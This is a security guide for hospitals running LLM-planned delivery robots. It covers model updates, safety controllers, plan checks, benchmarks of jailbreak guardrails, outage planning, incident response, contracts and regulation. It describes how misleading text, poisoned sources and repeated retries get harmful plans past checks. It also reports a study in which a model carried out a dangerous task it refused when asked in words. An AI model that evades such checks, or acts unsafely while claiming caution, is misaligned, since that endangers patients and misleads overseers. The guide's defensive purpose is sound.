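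The method may be hard to use with closed models, because training the distorting network requires access to the detector's internal calculations, which an AI company may not provide. The network is also trained for one detector, so it would probably need retraining whenever the company changed its model.

Another approach is to hide only certain objects. *Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception* (Choi et al., 2025) reports that its method met its privacy rules more than 95% of the time and that robots continued to work normally. If the hospital sent an image with each of its 4,000 daily deliveries, a 5% failure rate would still expose up to 200 images a day. The vendor can avoid this problem when planning deliveries by not sending images. It can also leave out patients' names and replace ward names with codes.

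### When the AI company changes the model

An AI company can make a robot less safe, even without an attack, by updating the model the robot uses. The new version may interpret the same prompt differently or format its reply in a way the robot's software can't read. The vendor's earlier safety tests covered only the old version.

In *RIPA*, the same misleading text succeeded every time with one language model and never with others. A vendor that tested only one of the resistant models would not have discovered that another was vulnerable. A model update could improve or worsen a robot's resistance, and the vendor can't tell which without testing again.

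Small changes in wording can also change how a robot behaves. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* describes research in which a robot behaved differently when told to "grab" a ball instead of "pick up" the ball. Retesting should therefore include reworded requests, as it does for downloaded models.

The vendor should ask the AI company for a fixed version of the model, much as it pins a software package. But the vendor doesn't have the model file, so it can't calculate a fingerprint to check that the version hasn't changed. It has to trust the company. The company might also alter a safety filter or a search tool around the model without changing the version name.

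A nightly test can reveal some of these changes. Suppose the current model breaks one of the hospital's planning rules in one request out of 1,000, and a new version does so in one out of 100. Across 4,000 deliveries a day, the number of bad plans would rise from about four to 40. If the vendor sends the same 300 test requests every night and failures are independent, it has a 95% chance each night of seeing at least one failure from the new version. The old version would also fail at least once on about 26% of nights, so a single failure should prompt more tests before the vendor concludes that the model has changed.

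The test requests shouldn't move any robots. The vendor should compare the destinations and actions in each plan, because a model can word the same plan differently from one night to the next.

AI companies eventually retire old versions of their models. Google has already released three versions of its Gemini Robotics-ER planner, and a robot that stays in use for 12 years could outlast many more. The robot vendor needs enough notice to test a replacement while the old version is still running. It can then move a few robots to the new version first, as it would with a firmware update.

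If a model's weights can be downloaded, a robot vendor can keep its own copy in case the host stops offering the model. *RIPA* ran several such models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, through a hosting company called Together AI. If the licence allowed, a vendor could move its copy of one of these models to another host or run it on its own computers. It would have to vet the copy first, and it would still depend on any outside host to run the right file.

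### What the protections cost

None of these protections covers every attack, and some make the planner less useful.

| Protection | What it costs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connections with certificate checks | Someone has to renew certificates before they expire, or the robots lose the planner | An intruder in the vendor cloud or at the AI company can still read and change messages |
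| Service key kept off the robots | The vendor has to run and secure a relay server | An intruder on the relay can use the key |
| Fixed model version with retesting | Engineers have to repeat the tests for each version, and improvements arrive later | The company retires the version, or the tests miss a rare fault |
| Less data in each request | The model may plan badly without enough context, and distorted images reduce accuracy | Timings and destinations can still reveal the hospital's routines |
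| AI company's tools turned off or limited to chosen sources | The vendor has to supply current information itself | An attacker poisons an approved source or puts misleading text in front of a camera |
| Signed logs | The vendor has to store and protect sensitive records | The logs can't show what happened inside the AI company's servers |

The hospital's vendor should start with certificate checks and turn off any tools it doesn't need, because both take little work and neither makes an ordinary delivery plan worse. Moving the service key to a relay takes more work, but the vendor already has a cloud that can run the relay.

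Signed logs help investigators find out what caused an attack, though they don't prevent one. Gong and colleagues write that missing model-update histories and missing records of robots' operation make it harder to assign responsibility after an accident. The vendor's log should record each request, plan and command, along with the model version that the AI company reported. The vendor should sign each entry and include the previous entry's fingerprint, so that deleting or editing an old entry breaks the chain of fingerprints. An outside party should also hold a recent fingerprint, because an intruder with the signing key could otherwise rewrite the whole log undetected.

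Images make these logs expensive to store and sensitive. Saving one 1.9 MB image for each of 4,000 daily deliveries would add 7.6 GB a day, and many of the images might show patients. The vendor can instead store just a fingerprint of each image, which would let investigators confirm whether a picture that surfaced later was the original. But if nobody kept the picture, they couldn't find out what the model had received.

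### Hosted, on site or on the robot

The vendor could avoid sending prompts to an AI company by running a downloaded model on a server in the hospital or on the robots.

Guo and Li measured an average response time of about 210 milliseconds from the hosted model that interpreted their robot's images. A robot moving at one metre per second travels 21 cm in that time. The model is therefore fast enough for planning a delivery but a poor choice for triggering an emergency stop, especially since some replies take longer than the average. Their robot completed 95% of single-action commands and 82% of tasks that depended on images. They attribute the image-task failures mainly to misinterpreted images, communication delays and inconsistent reply formats.

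Running a model on the robot removes the network delay, but a small computer may run the model so slowly that the total delay is longer. Antonazzi ran a full people detector on an NVIDIA Jetson TX2, a low-power computer for robots, and it processed one image per second. A robot moving at one metre per second would travel a metre between images. A Raspberry Pi 4 couldn't process one image in a reasonable time. The neural network that distorts images was much lighter and processed five images per second on the Jetson. A smaller, slightly less accurate version processed 16.

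These measurements don't show which option is faster, because Guo and Li timed a model that describes scenes and Antonazzi timed one that finds people. The Jetson TX2 is also an old design, and newer robot computers are considerably more powerful. A vendor has to time its own model on its own robot to find out which is faster.

A server in the hospital avoids relying on either the small computer or the outside network. Suppose it takes five seconds to plan each delivery and handles one request at a time. The hospital's 4,000 daily requests would keep it busy for about five and a half hours. However, a rush of 20 requests a minute would create 100 seconds of work every minute, so the hospital would need a second server or a way to process several requests at once.

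| | Hosted by an AI company | On a hospital server | On each robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Depends on the internet and the company's load | Depends on the local network and the server's load | No network delay, but a small computer may be slow |
| Capability | Can use the largest models | Limited by the server and by which models are downloadable | Usually limited to small models |
| Privacy | The company receives every prompt | Prompts can stay in the hospital | Prompts can stay on the robot |
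| Who vets the model | The company vets the weights, and the vendor can test only the answers | The vendor, with access to the weights | The vendor, with access to the weights |
| Who patches it | The company, sometimes without notice | The vendor or the hospital | The vendor, on all 200 robots |

A local model isn't automatically safer. The LeRobot flaw was in the connection between a robot and the separate computer that ran its model, and a hospital might well use the same setup on site. A vendor that brings the model in-house also takes on the file checks, backdoor tests and urgent patches that it could previously leave largely to the AI company, and a small vendor may do that work less well.

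Privacy is a stronger reason to run the model locally, particularly if the robot must interpret images of patients. For routine deliveries, the hospital may not need a language model. If nurses choose the medicine and the ward from a menu, the dispatch program can plan the trip from those choices, and the vendor can reserve the hosted model for unusual requests.

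## Keeping a robot safe when a supplier is compromised or unavailable

A hospital can vet every supplier and still receive a malicious update or lose access to a vendor's cloud. Its robots should therefore be built so that losing any one dependency doesn't injure anyone, whether the cause is an attack, a mistake or a bankruptcy. This requires a safety controller that works without the AI or the network, and a check on every plan before the motors carry it out.

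### A safety controller with no network connection

Engineers call the usual design Simplex. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists its parts: a capable controller that may contain AI, a monitor, a simpler controller that engineers have verified, and a switch between the two controllers. The capable controller normally drives. The monitor keeps checking whether the simpler controller could still bring the robot to a safe stop from its current position and speed, and the switch gives that controller the motors before a safe stop becomes impossible. This check doesn't depend on why the capable controller is driving badly, so Simplex can protect against a sabotaged model as well as a badly trained one.

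*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) applies Simplex to mobile robots. The robots stayed safe when the researchers injected faults and when a controller trained by imitation learning was driving. Engineers can rely on the simple backup controller only in situations from which they have shown it can recover, so a cautious analysis makes it take over more often than necessary, which restricts the robot's movement.

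On the hospital's robots, the safety controller could be a small separate computer wired to the bumpers, the emergency-stop button and the motors' power supply. It would measure speed at the wheels and intervene above 1.5 m/s, limit how hard the robot can push, and stop the robot if it enters a forbidden zone such as the top of a staircase. The controller needs its own distance sensor, preferably from a different maker than the main lidar, because otherwise one tampered sensor could give both computers false readings.

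Nobody should be able to change these limits remotely. The vendor cloud may lower the robots' ordinary speed limit, but raising the safety controller's limit should require a technician to unlock a panel and plug in a cable. At 15 minutes per robot, changing all 200 would take 50 hours. That is a lot of work, but an attacker would also have to open each robot's panel and plug in a cable.

*Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance for critical infrastructure operators from the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC), warns that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Its reasons are that AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can invent false information, so the warning applies even when nobody has attacked the model.

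Stopping is the one remote command worth allowing, since it can't make the robot go faster or further. The rescue robot in *Athena* (2026) has a radio emergency stop that cuts the power if no message arrives within 300 milliseconds, so a broken transmitter stops the robot, but so does anyone who jams the radio. A hospital that used this design would have to accept some false stops.

### Why cutting the power doesn't work for a humanoid

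Cutting the power can safely stop a wheeled robot whose brakes close when the power goes off, but a walking humanoid would fall over. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety system built around a Unitree G1 that moved small cubes between two workstations. When someone crossed a light beam or pressed the emergency stop, a certified safety computer outside the robot sent it a wireless command to halt and stay balanced.

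The researchers cut the connection in four ways, three times each. The G1 came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. From the separate delays, they calculated a worst-case response of about 1.1 seconds to someone entering the area, most of it the time the robot needs to stop walking. If the command arrives mid-step, the robot has to put its foot down first. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s, the speed designers assume, would cover 1.76 m in that time, more than the shorter side of the 3 m by 1.5 m work area.

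The halt also depends on the G1's balancing software, which runs on an ordinary computer with no safety rating. The Bluetooth flaws in the G1 allowed an attacker to take full control of that computer, and the attacker could then presumably make the robot ignore the halt command. Ding and colleagues don't claim that the whole system meets a safety standard. For deliveries on level floors, the hospital can avoid the problem by choosing robots with wheels.

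### Checking each plan before the motors act on it

The safety controller prevents collisions, but it can't detect that a robot is taking morphine to the wrong ward. A separate program has to compare each plan with the job the robot was given. Nagaraja and colleagues found no such program in the system they analysed. One part checked the form of the user's request, another passed on whatever the model returned, and a third sent the commands to the robot.

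For the delivery robots, the program would make three checks:

1. Every action is on a fixed list, such as driving to a named place, waiting, calling a lift or unlocking the drawer.
2. Every value is within range, so that the destination is on the map and the speed is below the limit.
3. The plan matches the nurse's order, which reaches the program without passing through the language model.

The program that checks the planner's commands should run on the robot, and the planner must have no other way to send commands to the motors. On a ROS 2 robot, the builder has to configure the motor driver to accept commands only from the checking program.

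Limits on a robot's range and speed are not enough to keep it safe. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to a small robot arm whose control software limited only how far and how fast it moved. The model was instructed to put vitamins in a children's snack bowl, chocolate on a cat's platter and a knife in a toy basket. It attempted the task in all 15 trials and completed four. It gave up on the other 11 because it had trouble handling the objects, never because of the danger.

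Grover then showed the same model the opening camera images from each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It declined all 15 times, and it accepted all 15 harmless instructions. Grover did not test the question in a live control loop, and with 15 trials the true refusal rate could be as low as 80%. The extra question would still take little effort to add, but it would need to go to another developer's model, as in the second-model check for downloaded models.

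### How much the checks catch

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six published checks on a simulated household robot. The tests used 300 safe instructions and 300 harmful ones, disguised in five ways to get past the safety training of the robot's planner, GPT-4o. The table shows four of the checks, in their text-only versions.

| Check | What it examines | Attacks missed | Attacks that ended in harm | Safe tasks blocked | Checking time per task |
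|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | All | 48% | None | None |
| AgentSpec | Each action, using fixed rules | 80% | 36% | 3% | Almost none |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | The instruction, before planning | 40% | 20% | 3% | Under 1 second |
| EMBGuard | The finished plan | 38% | 20% | 31% | Under 1 second |
| RoboSafe | Each action, with a language model's help | 7% | 6% | 91% | 23 seconds |

RoboSafe stopped the most attacks, but it also blocked so many harmless tasks that the robot could hardly work. If it blocked the hospital's deliveries at the same rate, only about 360 of the 4,000 a day would go ahead. Its developers' paper, *RoboSafe* (2025), had reported that it identified hazards precisely. A buyer should therefore ask for results from an independent test that includes plenty of harmless tasks.

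Llama Guard 3 Vision had the best average score across all the measures, but in this form it would be a poor defence against a compromised supplier. It checks the person's instruction, and the nurse's request would be harmless even if the hosted model were sabotaged. The hospital needs a check on the robot's plan or on each action.

AgentSpec's fixed rules did badly partly because a household robot can handle many objects in many ways. A delivery robot has a few dozen destinations and perhaps ten actions, so the vendor can write rules for almost everything it should do. Fixed rules would probably catch far more on a delivery robot, though nobody appears to have measured this on hospital robots.

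In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) test their own system, SafeGate. A language model lists the possible dangers of a command, and fixed rules then decide whether to accept it, reject it or ask a person. SafeGate accepted 77 of 83 safe commands and none of 100 unsafe ones, while two older systems, SELP and RoboGuard, accepted 26 and 39 of the unsafe commands. SafeGate asked for clarification on only 28% of the ambiguous commands. Because the test used just 100 unsafe commands, the true rate at which SafeGate accepts them could still be about 3%. Obi and colleagues also wrote the library of dangers that SafeGate relies on, so an outside test might be less favourable.

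### Harm from a series of permitted actions

A sabotaged planner could send ten delivery robots, one by one, to wait beside the same fire exit. Driving there and waiting are both permitted actions, and every robot stays within its speed limit, but together they block the exit. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) similarly describes the risks of long robot tasks as often delayed and the product of several steps.

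Obi and colleagues tested 30 simulated tasks in which the danger came from a combination of harmless elements, from missing information, or from what the robot left behind. SafeGate blocked all 30, while RoboGuard allowed 28. For each accepted task, SafeGate also writes a "contract" with three kinds of condition, and the hospital's vendor could write similar ones:

- Some conditions must hold throughout. For example, no more than one robot may wait within three metres of an exit.
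- Others must hold before a particular action, such as a nurse scanning a badge before the drawer unlocks.
- The rest stop the robot at once, for example when something presses the bumper.

The condition about exits depends on where the other robots are. A program on a single robot can't enforce it alone, so the hospital would need a local server that tracks the whole fleet.

Conditions can also change after a check has approved an action. In simulations reported in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a separate checking layer stopped 96% of unauthorised actions before they began. Other methods did this equally well but did not monitor actions once they had started. When conditions changed during an action, an unsupervised robot always carried on unsafely. With continued monitoring, it did so 22% of the time, and the safety controller still has to handle those cases.

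Retries weaken a check, and many planners respond to a rejection by proposing another plan. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, give the example of a check that wrongly accepts 5% of dangerous plans. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one dangerous plan is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after 50, so a planner that keeps trying can get one accepted without being malicious. Stopping after three rejections and calling a person would limit the chance to 14%.

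Wan and colleagues propose a more thorough check. It first uses the sensor data to work out the complete set of actions that are safe at that moment, independently of the planner's proposals, and then permits only actions in that set. If the set contains no dangerous action, the check blocks every dangerous action the planner proposes, however many times it tries.

They also prove a limit that applies to every check. If the sensors give identical readings for an empty corridor and one with a patient in it, the chance of permitting the dangerous trip and the chance of refusing the safe one must add up to at least 1. A check that permits no more than 5% of the dangerous trips would therefore have to refuse at least 95% of the safe ones. A poisoned vision model can create this situation, and only another sensor can resolve it.

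### Fewer connections, and what each restriction costs

The hospital can put the robots on their own network behind a firewall and block connections from one robot to another. A compromised robot then can't easily reach patient records or infect other robots over Wi-Fi. The hospital has to maintain another network, though, and make a specific opening in the firewall for each lift and door the robots use. Separating the network doesn't affect Bluetooth, so the hospital also needs to turn that off.

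The firewall should also allow outgoing connections only to a short list of addresses, such as the vendor's broker and update server. This would probably have blocked the tunnel on the Unitree Go1, because owners would have known of no reason to allow it. But the list can't stop an attack that comes through the vendor's own cloud, and it breaks deliveries whenever the vendor moves a server without warning.

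Running the robots locally removes more of the risk. A dispatch server in the hospital would store the maps, check logins and plan trips from a menu, so the robots could work without an internet connection. The hospital itself would then have to secure and repair the server, including at weekends.

Isolated robots also miss security updates. If the hospital connects them once a month, a fix waits 15 days on average and up to a month. They also get late notice when the vendor cancels a stolen certificate. A reasonable compromise is for staff to download signed updates to a local server, check them there, and install urgent ones within a few days.

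Governments increasingly advise preparing for isolation in advance. *CI Fortify* (2026), from ASD's ACSC, sets out a sequence for critical infrastructure that starts with identifying vital systems and ends with testing an isolation plan. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* adds that dependence on shared services such as time synchronisation can break an isolated system, and that the plan should exist on paper. A hospital could easily overlook both points.

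Staff also need to practise working without the robots. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* tells operators to maintain the ability to run their equipment manually. For the hospital, this means having porters make deliveries. If each delivery takes ten minutes on foot, 4,000 a day would require 83 porters working eight-hour shifts, which is unrealistic. The most urgent tenth would require nine porters, and the hospital should decide now which deliveries that tenth includes.

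### How far a robot travels after losing its connection

Losing the connection is most dangerous when a robot receives its steering commands over the network. Nagaraja and colleagues warn that a robot without a fail-safe may continue its last action indefinitely. The usual remedy is a timer that applies the brakes if no new message arrives within a set time.

A robot moving at speed *v* that waits for time *t* and then brakes at a constant rate *a* travels *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) before it stops. At 1.5 m/s, with a 0.5-second wait and braking at 1.5 m/s², it travels 0.75 m before braking and 0.75 m while braking, or 1.5 m in all.

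| Wait before braking | Total distance from 1.5 m/s | Total distance from 0.75 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.90 m | 0.26 m |
| 0.3 s | 1.20 m | 0.41 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.50 m | 0.56 m |
| 1 s | 2.25 m | 0.94 m |
| 2 s | 3.75 m | 1.69 m |
| 9.5 s | 15.00 m | 7.31 m |

Each extra tenth of a second of waiting adds 15 cm at full speed. Halving the speed helps more than removing the wait: at half speed, the robot stops in 0.56 m even with a 0.5-second wait, while at full speed it needs 0.75 m even if it starts braking immediately. *A3P5 NEMESIS Integrated Rover Design for Environmental Reconnaissance and Robotic Sampling* (2026) uses the same formula with a 15 cm safety margin and notes that a lower speed can matter more than a small cut in delay. A wet floor or a heavy load would lengthen these distances. With brakes half as effective, the robot would need 2.25 m at full speed with a 0.5-second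 wait.

The wait in the last row comes from *See Something, Say Something* (2026). Calls to cloud models took about 9.5 seconds, and the robot switched to simple local rules if the whole process exceeded 20 seconds. Such delays are acceptable for sending a hazard warning, which was the robot's job, but not for braking.

A robot that avoids obstacles by itself can wait much longer for its next instruction. The robot in *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity* (2026) allows 15 seconds for each cloud request and holds its position if it reaches a waypoint before the reply arrives. A delivery robot shouldn't just stop where it is, though, because it might be in a lift or a fire doorway. It should finish the current stretch at reduced speed and stop at the nearest parking spot on its stored map. Nurses should be able to open its drawer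 without the cloud.

The hospital should measure all this on a loaded robot. *A3P5 NEMESIS* suggests testing with outdated commands, a lost receiver, low voltage, missing sensor data and a controller restart, and recording how long the robot takes to detect the problem and how far it travels.

### Two services that disappeared without an attack

Embodied, the American company that made Moxie, a talking robot for children, closed in 2024. Moxie's conversations depended on the company's servers, so even an undamaged robot stood to lose its main function. Embodied later offered software that let owners run a replacement server at home. The case suggests that buyers should ask for similar software before the purchase, while the vendor still has staff to build it. Readers relying on this case should confirm the details in Embodied's own notices.

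A healthy supplier can also be forced to withdraw a service. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). They returned on 1 July. It is not known whether any robot used them, but an outage of that length would cover about 76,000 of the hospital's deliveries. A vendor that relies on one hosted model therefore needs a tested alternative, such as another company's model, a downloaded one or the menu. The alternative has to pass the same tests as the main model, and the vendor should run real deliveries on it a few times a year to check that it still works.

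### Responding to an incident

The right first move depends on what the staff see.

| Sign | First action |
|---|---|
| A robot moves dangerously or ignores its limits | Press the emergency stop, and halt the rest of the fleet |
| Robots move normally but contact an unknown address | Send them to their parking spots, then disconnect their network |
| The vendor reports a stolen signing key | Block all updates, and keep the robots on local dispatch if nothing else looks wrong |
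| The cloud or the hosted model is down, with no sign of attack | Switch to local dispatch and the menu |

For a suspected attack, the hospital can then work through these steps:

1. Stop or isolate the fleet. Staff need a way to do this that doesn't pass through the vendor cloud, which may be the part under attack. One person on duty should be able to halt all 200 robots before an attacker slowed by the broker's limit on new orders could reach them. Porters collect any medicines from the robots and take over the urgent deliveries.

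2. Revoke credentials. The vendor cancels the robots' certificates, the dispatch program's login, staff tokens and the key for the hosted model, working from a computer that the attacker hasn't touched. With separate credentials for each robot, it can start with the affected ones. New credentials wait until the robots are clean, or the attacker may steal those too.

3. Preserve the logs. The team copies records from the robots, the firewall, the vendor cloud and the AI company, and makes full copies of the storage in several robots before anyone erases them. It leaves at least one isolated robot switched on, because some evidence exists only in working memory.

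4. Restore known-good firmware and models. The good copy has to date from before the attack began, which may be weeks before anyone noticed it. It should include adapters, stored prompts, maps and calibration data as well as programs. Rollback protection may reject an older version, in which case the vendor has to sign the clean software again under a higher number. If the attacker had the signing key, the vendor must replace the key first. TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* describes recovery as restoring systems while they are still isolated. A clean robot that reconnects too early could catch the same infection again.

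5. Retest. One robot repeats the checks on its files, its outgoing connections and the updates it should refuse. The team also measures its stopping distance and confirms that the safety controller's limits are unchanged. If the attack came through the cloud, the vendor repeats the tests with two accounts.

6. Return to service in stages. Ten robots go back to work first, on routes away from the most vulnerable patients, while staff watch their movements and connections. The rest follow in groups over several weeks. The porters stay on call until the last group has returned, and the hospital keeps the storage copies in case the attacker's program turns out to have been waiting for a later date.

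## Purchase terms, laws and the handling of reported flaws

The hospital needs the vendor's help for most of these checks and repairs, and it has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. Afterwards, a vendor that promised nothing can refuse to name its suppliers, charge extra for security fixes or end support after three years. The law covers only some of these points, so the hospital should put the rest in the contract.

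### Seven terms a hospital can enforce

A purchase term helps only if both sides can tell whether the vendor has kept it. A seven-day deadline is therefore more useful than a requirement to follow "good security practice", because the two sides can dispute what that phrase means.

| Term | Evidence to demand | Weak answer to reject |
|---|---|---|
| Component list | SBOMs for this firmware version and for the vendor cloud, plus a list of chips that run software and of every AI model, adapter and stored prompt | "Our components are confidential" |
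| Disclosure of every remote connection | A list of addresses with the owner, purpose and data for each, which the hospital compares with its own log | "It only connects for maintenance" |
| Support period | A written end date for security updates that also covers the lidar, the motor controllers and the cloud | "We support our products for their lifetime" |
| Deadline for fixes | The dates on which the vendor learned of its last few flaws, fixed them and told customers | "We take security very seriously" |
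| Notice of changed suppliers or models | The AI company's terms for changing and retiring models, and a notice the vendor has sent to other customers | "You'll always have the latest version" |
| Right to test | Signed permission that names the robots, accounts and test server | "An outside firm has already tested it", without the firm's report |
| Operation after the vendor closes | A day of real deliveries with the vendor cloud disconnected | "We're financially strong" |

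The time allowed for a fix should start when anyone reports the flaw to the vendor. Otherwise, a vendor could delay the deadline indefinitely by never confirming the flaw. The hospital might ask for fixes within seven days for cloud flaws and 30 days for firmware flaws. Firmware needs more testing because a rushed update could itself make 200 robots dangerous. The vendor may refuse to promise a date for fixing a flaw in another company's part, but it can still promise a workaround by the deadline, such as turning off the faulty function.

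Some fixes need a technician at each robot. CSL (2026), a connectivity company, advises buyers to multiply the cost of a visit by the number of units when comparing products. At €100 per robot, each such fix would cost this hospital €20,000, so the contract should specify who pays.

A vendor can't give more notice of a model change than it receives. If the AI company retires a model with 60 days' notice, a vendor that promised the hospital 90 days can't keep that promise, and the hospital should plan for 60.

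For the last term, the vendor can deposit its source code, build tools and instructions with an independent company, which releases them to customers if support stops. An engineer should build the firmware from the deposit once, because missing parts may go unnoticed until someone needs them. Customers would also need the signing key, but depositing it would create another copy for someone to steal. It is safer to let customers install a new public key through a procedure that requires opening each robot.

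The contract should also define "closes" broadly. Zebra wound down Fetch's robot business without going bankrupt, so a term that applied only in bankruptcy would not have helped Fetch's customers. A missed deadline for a serious security fix is a better trigger than bankruptcy.

The hospital can give the vendor a reason to comply by holding back part of the price until the test robot passes its checks, and by keeping the right to return the fleet if the vendor later breaks a term. A clinic buying three robots probably can't get all these terms on its own, but it may be able to buy through a group that negotiates for many hospitals.

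### What the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It entered into force in December 2024, but its duties start in stages. Manufacturers have had to report certain flaws and incidents since 11 September 2026, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a page from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre. Companies had previously disclosed flaws mainly on a voluntary basis, according to *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026). The remaining rules, including those on security by design and technical documentation, apply from 11 December 2027, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*.

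Under Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that learns of a flaw attackers are already using has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. Its final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The manufacturer must also report severe incidents, including any that could put malicious code into a product, so an intrusion into its build system would count. It must also tell affected users. Freshfields' *Cyber Resilience Act reporting obligations take effect on 11 September 2026* (2026) notes that these duties also cover products already on the EU market.

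However, the duty to report exploited flaws doesn't cover a flaw that only a researcher has found. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports no public evidence of criminals using the Shark flaw, so SharkNinja probably would not have had to report it even under the current rules. A hospital that wants to hear about such flaws needs a contract term that requires the supplier to disclose them.

From December 2027, manufacturers must also fix flaws without delay and keep an SBOM that covers at least the product's direct dependencies, though the Act doesn't require them to give it to customers. They must set a support period that reflects how long people are likely to use the product, normally at least five years. If a vendor could justify a five-year support period, a hospital that kept its robots for 12 years would have no guaranteed support for the last seven. Most of these rules won't apply to robots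 sold before December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them later, so a hospital buying now should ask for the same protections by contract.

A robot may be branded, imported and built by three different companies. CSL suggests asking who reports under the Act for the product and whom to contact about a security problem. A good answer names a firm and a person or team.

### Where a hosted AI model falls

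The Act treats some cloud services as part of the product and calls them "remote data processing". The European Commission's draft guidance of March 2026 divided the definition into three elements, according to Sorena, which publishes a commercial guide to the Act. Under Article 3, the processing must happen at a distance, the manufacturer must have designed the software or been responsible for its design, and the product must be unable to perform one of its functions without the processing.

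The vendor cloud that the hospital uses should meet all three conditions, even if it runs on rented servers, because the vendor wrote the software that checks logins and sends orders. A missing ownership check like Unitree's would therefore count as a security failure in the robot itself once the full rules apply.

The hosted language model probably falls outside the definition, because the AI company designed it for customers in general. If the vendor downloaded a similar model and ran it in its own software on the vendor cloud, that service would probably count as part of the robot. The result depends on who is responsible for the software, not on how much harm a bad plan could do. The vendor must still consider the hosted model when assessing the robot's risks. According to opensourcesolutions.pro, the Commission approved its guidance on 27 July 2026, so a vendor that claims its model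 is outside the Act should be able to cite the relevant passage.

The other main rules and standards deal mostly with the machine or with the way a company develops it.

| Law or standard | Status in December 2026 | Relevance to a delivery robot | Hosted AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive | Covers the robot as a machine | No separate rules unless it performs a safety function, but its commands must not make the robot dangerous |
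| ISO 10218:2025 | Voluntary | Written for industrial robots, so it doesn't fit a hospital delivery robot | Outside the robot, so the company that installs the robot has to consider it in the risk assessment |
| IEC 62443 | Voluntary series for industrial control systems | Useful for judging the vendor's development process and components | Outside a certificate for the robot, but an assessment of the whole system should include the connection |
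| GB/T 45502-2025 | Recommended Chinese standard | Written for service robots | The vendor should name the clause, if any, that covers outside services |

The Machinery Regulation supports the case for a separate safety controller. Its Annex III requires that a connection to a remote device not create a hazard, and that control systems withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create one. A vendor would struggle to defend a robot under these requirements if an intruder in the vendor's cloud could raise the robot's top speed without limit.

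"We comply with IEC 62443" is a weak answer from a supplier because the series has many parts. Part 4-1 covers how a company develops its products, and Part 4-2 covers the security features of components. A Part 4-1 certificate means that an assessor approved the company's development process, not that the robot being purchased is secure. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 added cybersecurity requirements for cases where an attack could affect safety, but a certificate for a factory arm is not evidence that a robot in the hospital's corridors is secure.

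VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* describes GB/T 45502-2025 as a security baseline for service robots, so it is a closer match. However, "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, which a vendor normally has to follow only if a contract or another rule requires it. For all of these standards, the hospital should ask for the certificate and the exact part, edition and clause behind each claim, and check them against the official text before signing.

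### Restrictions on foreign-made robots

In the United States, whether a hospital may buy a robot can depend on where it was made. On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), whose approval most electronic devices need before sale, added foreign-made mobile robots to its Covered List of equipment that poses a national security risk. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), new models of these robots generally can't get approval. Shops can still sell models the FCC had already approved, owners can keep their robots, and the restriction doesn't affect purchases by the federal government.

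*Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists delivery robots as restricted and fixed factory arms as an exception. A new robot avoids the restriction if it is made in the US and domestic parts account for more than 65% of its cost. Ordinary off-the-shelf products don't have to meet the 65% test. An American company that builds its robots in Germany faces the same rule as a Chinese company. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, can exempt a product, but the firm considers this highly unlikely for one that relies heavily on Chinese suppliers.

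The restriction also affects robots already in use. Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* quotes an FCC notice that allows software and firmware updates for approved robots until at least 1 January 2029. A hospital that bought a robot in 2026 and kept it for 12 years would need updates until 2038. Hardware changes may need fresh approval. In October, the FCC granted its first waiver for hardware changes to an already approved robot, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reports that Intel received a waiver for foreign-made factory robots, apparently the same one.

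Since 13 October, the FCC has also refused to approve some devices with processing components from companies on the Covered List, wherever the finished device comes from. It has already blocked two products that contained parts from Huawei's chip subsidiary, HiSilicon. *Covered List Roundup* notes that no central list names every company whose components trigger the ban. An American hospital therefore needs the hardware component list for legal reasons too. Morrison Foerster suggests that buyers ask suppliers to guarantee that a product isn't on the Covered List, to report any change promptly and to pay for removal and replacement if the guarantee proves wrong.

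Congress has considered measures aimed more directly at China. In July, *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (Chen, 2026) reported that the House of Representatives had passed a bill to stop the US military from using Chinese robots. Another bill, the GUARD Act, concerns humanoids and four-legged robots from adversary countries. A House subcommittee was still examining it in late July, according to *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (IANS, 2026).

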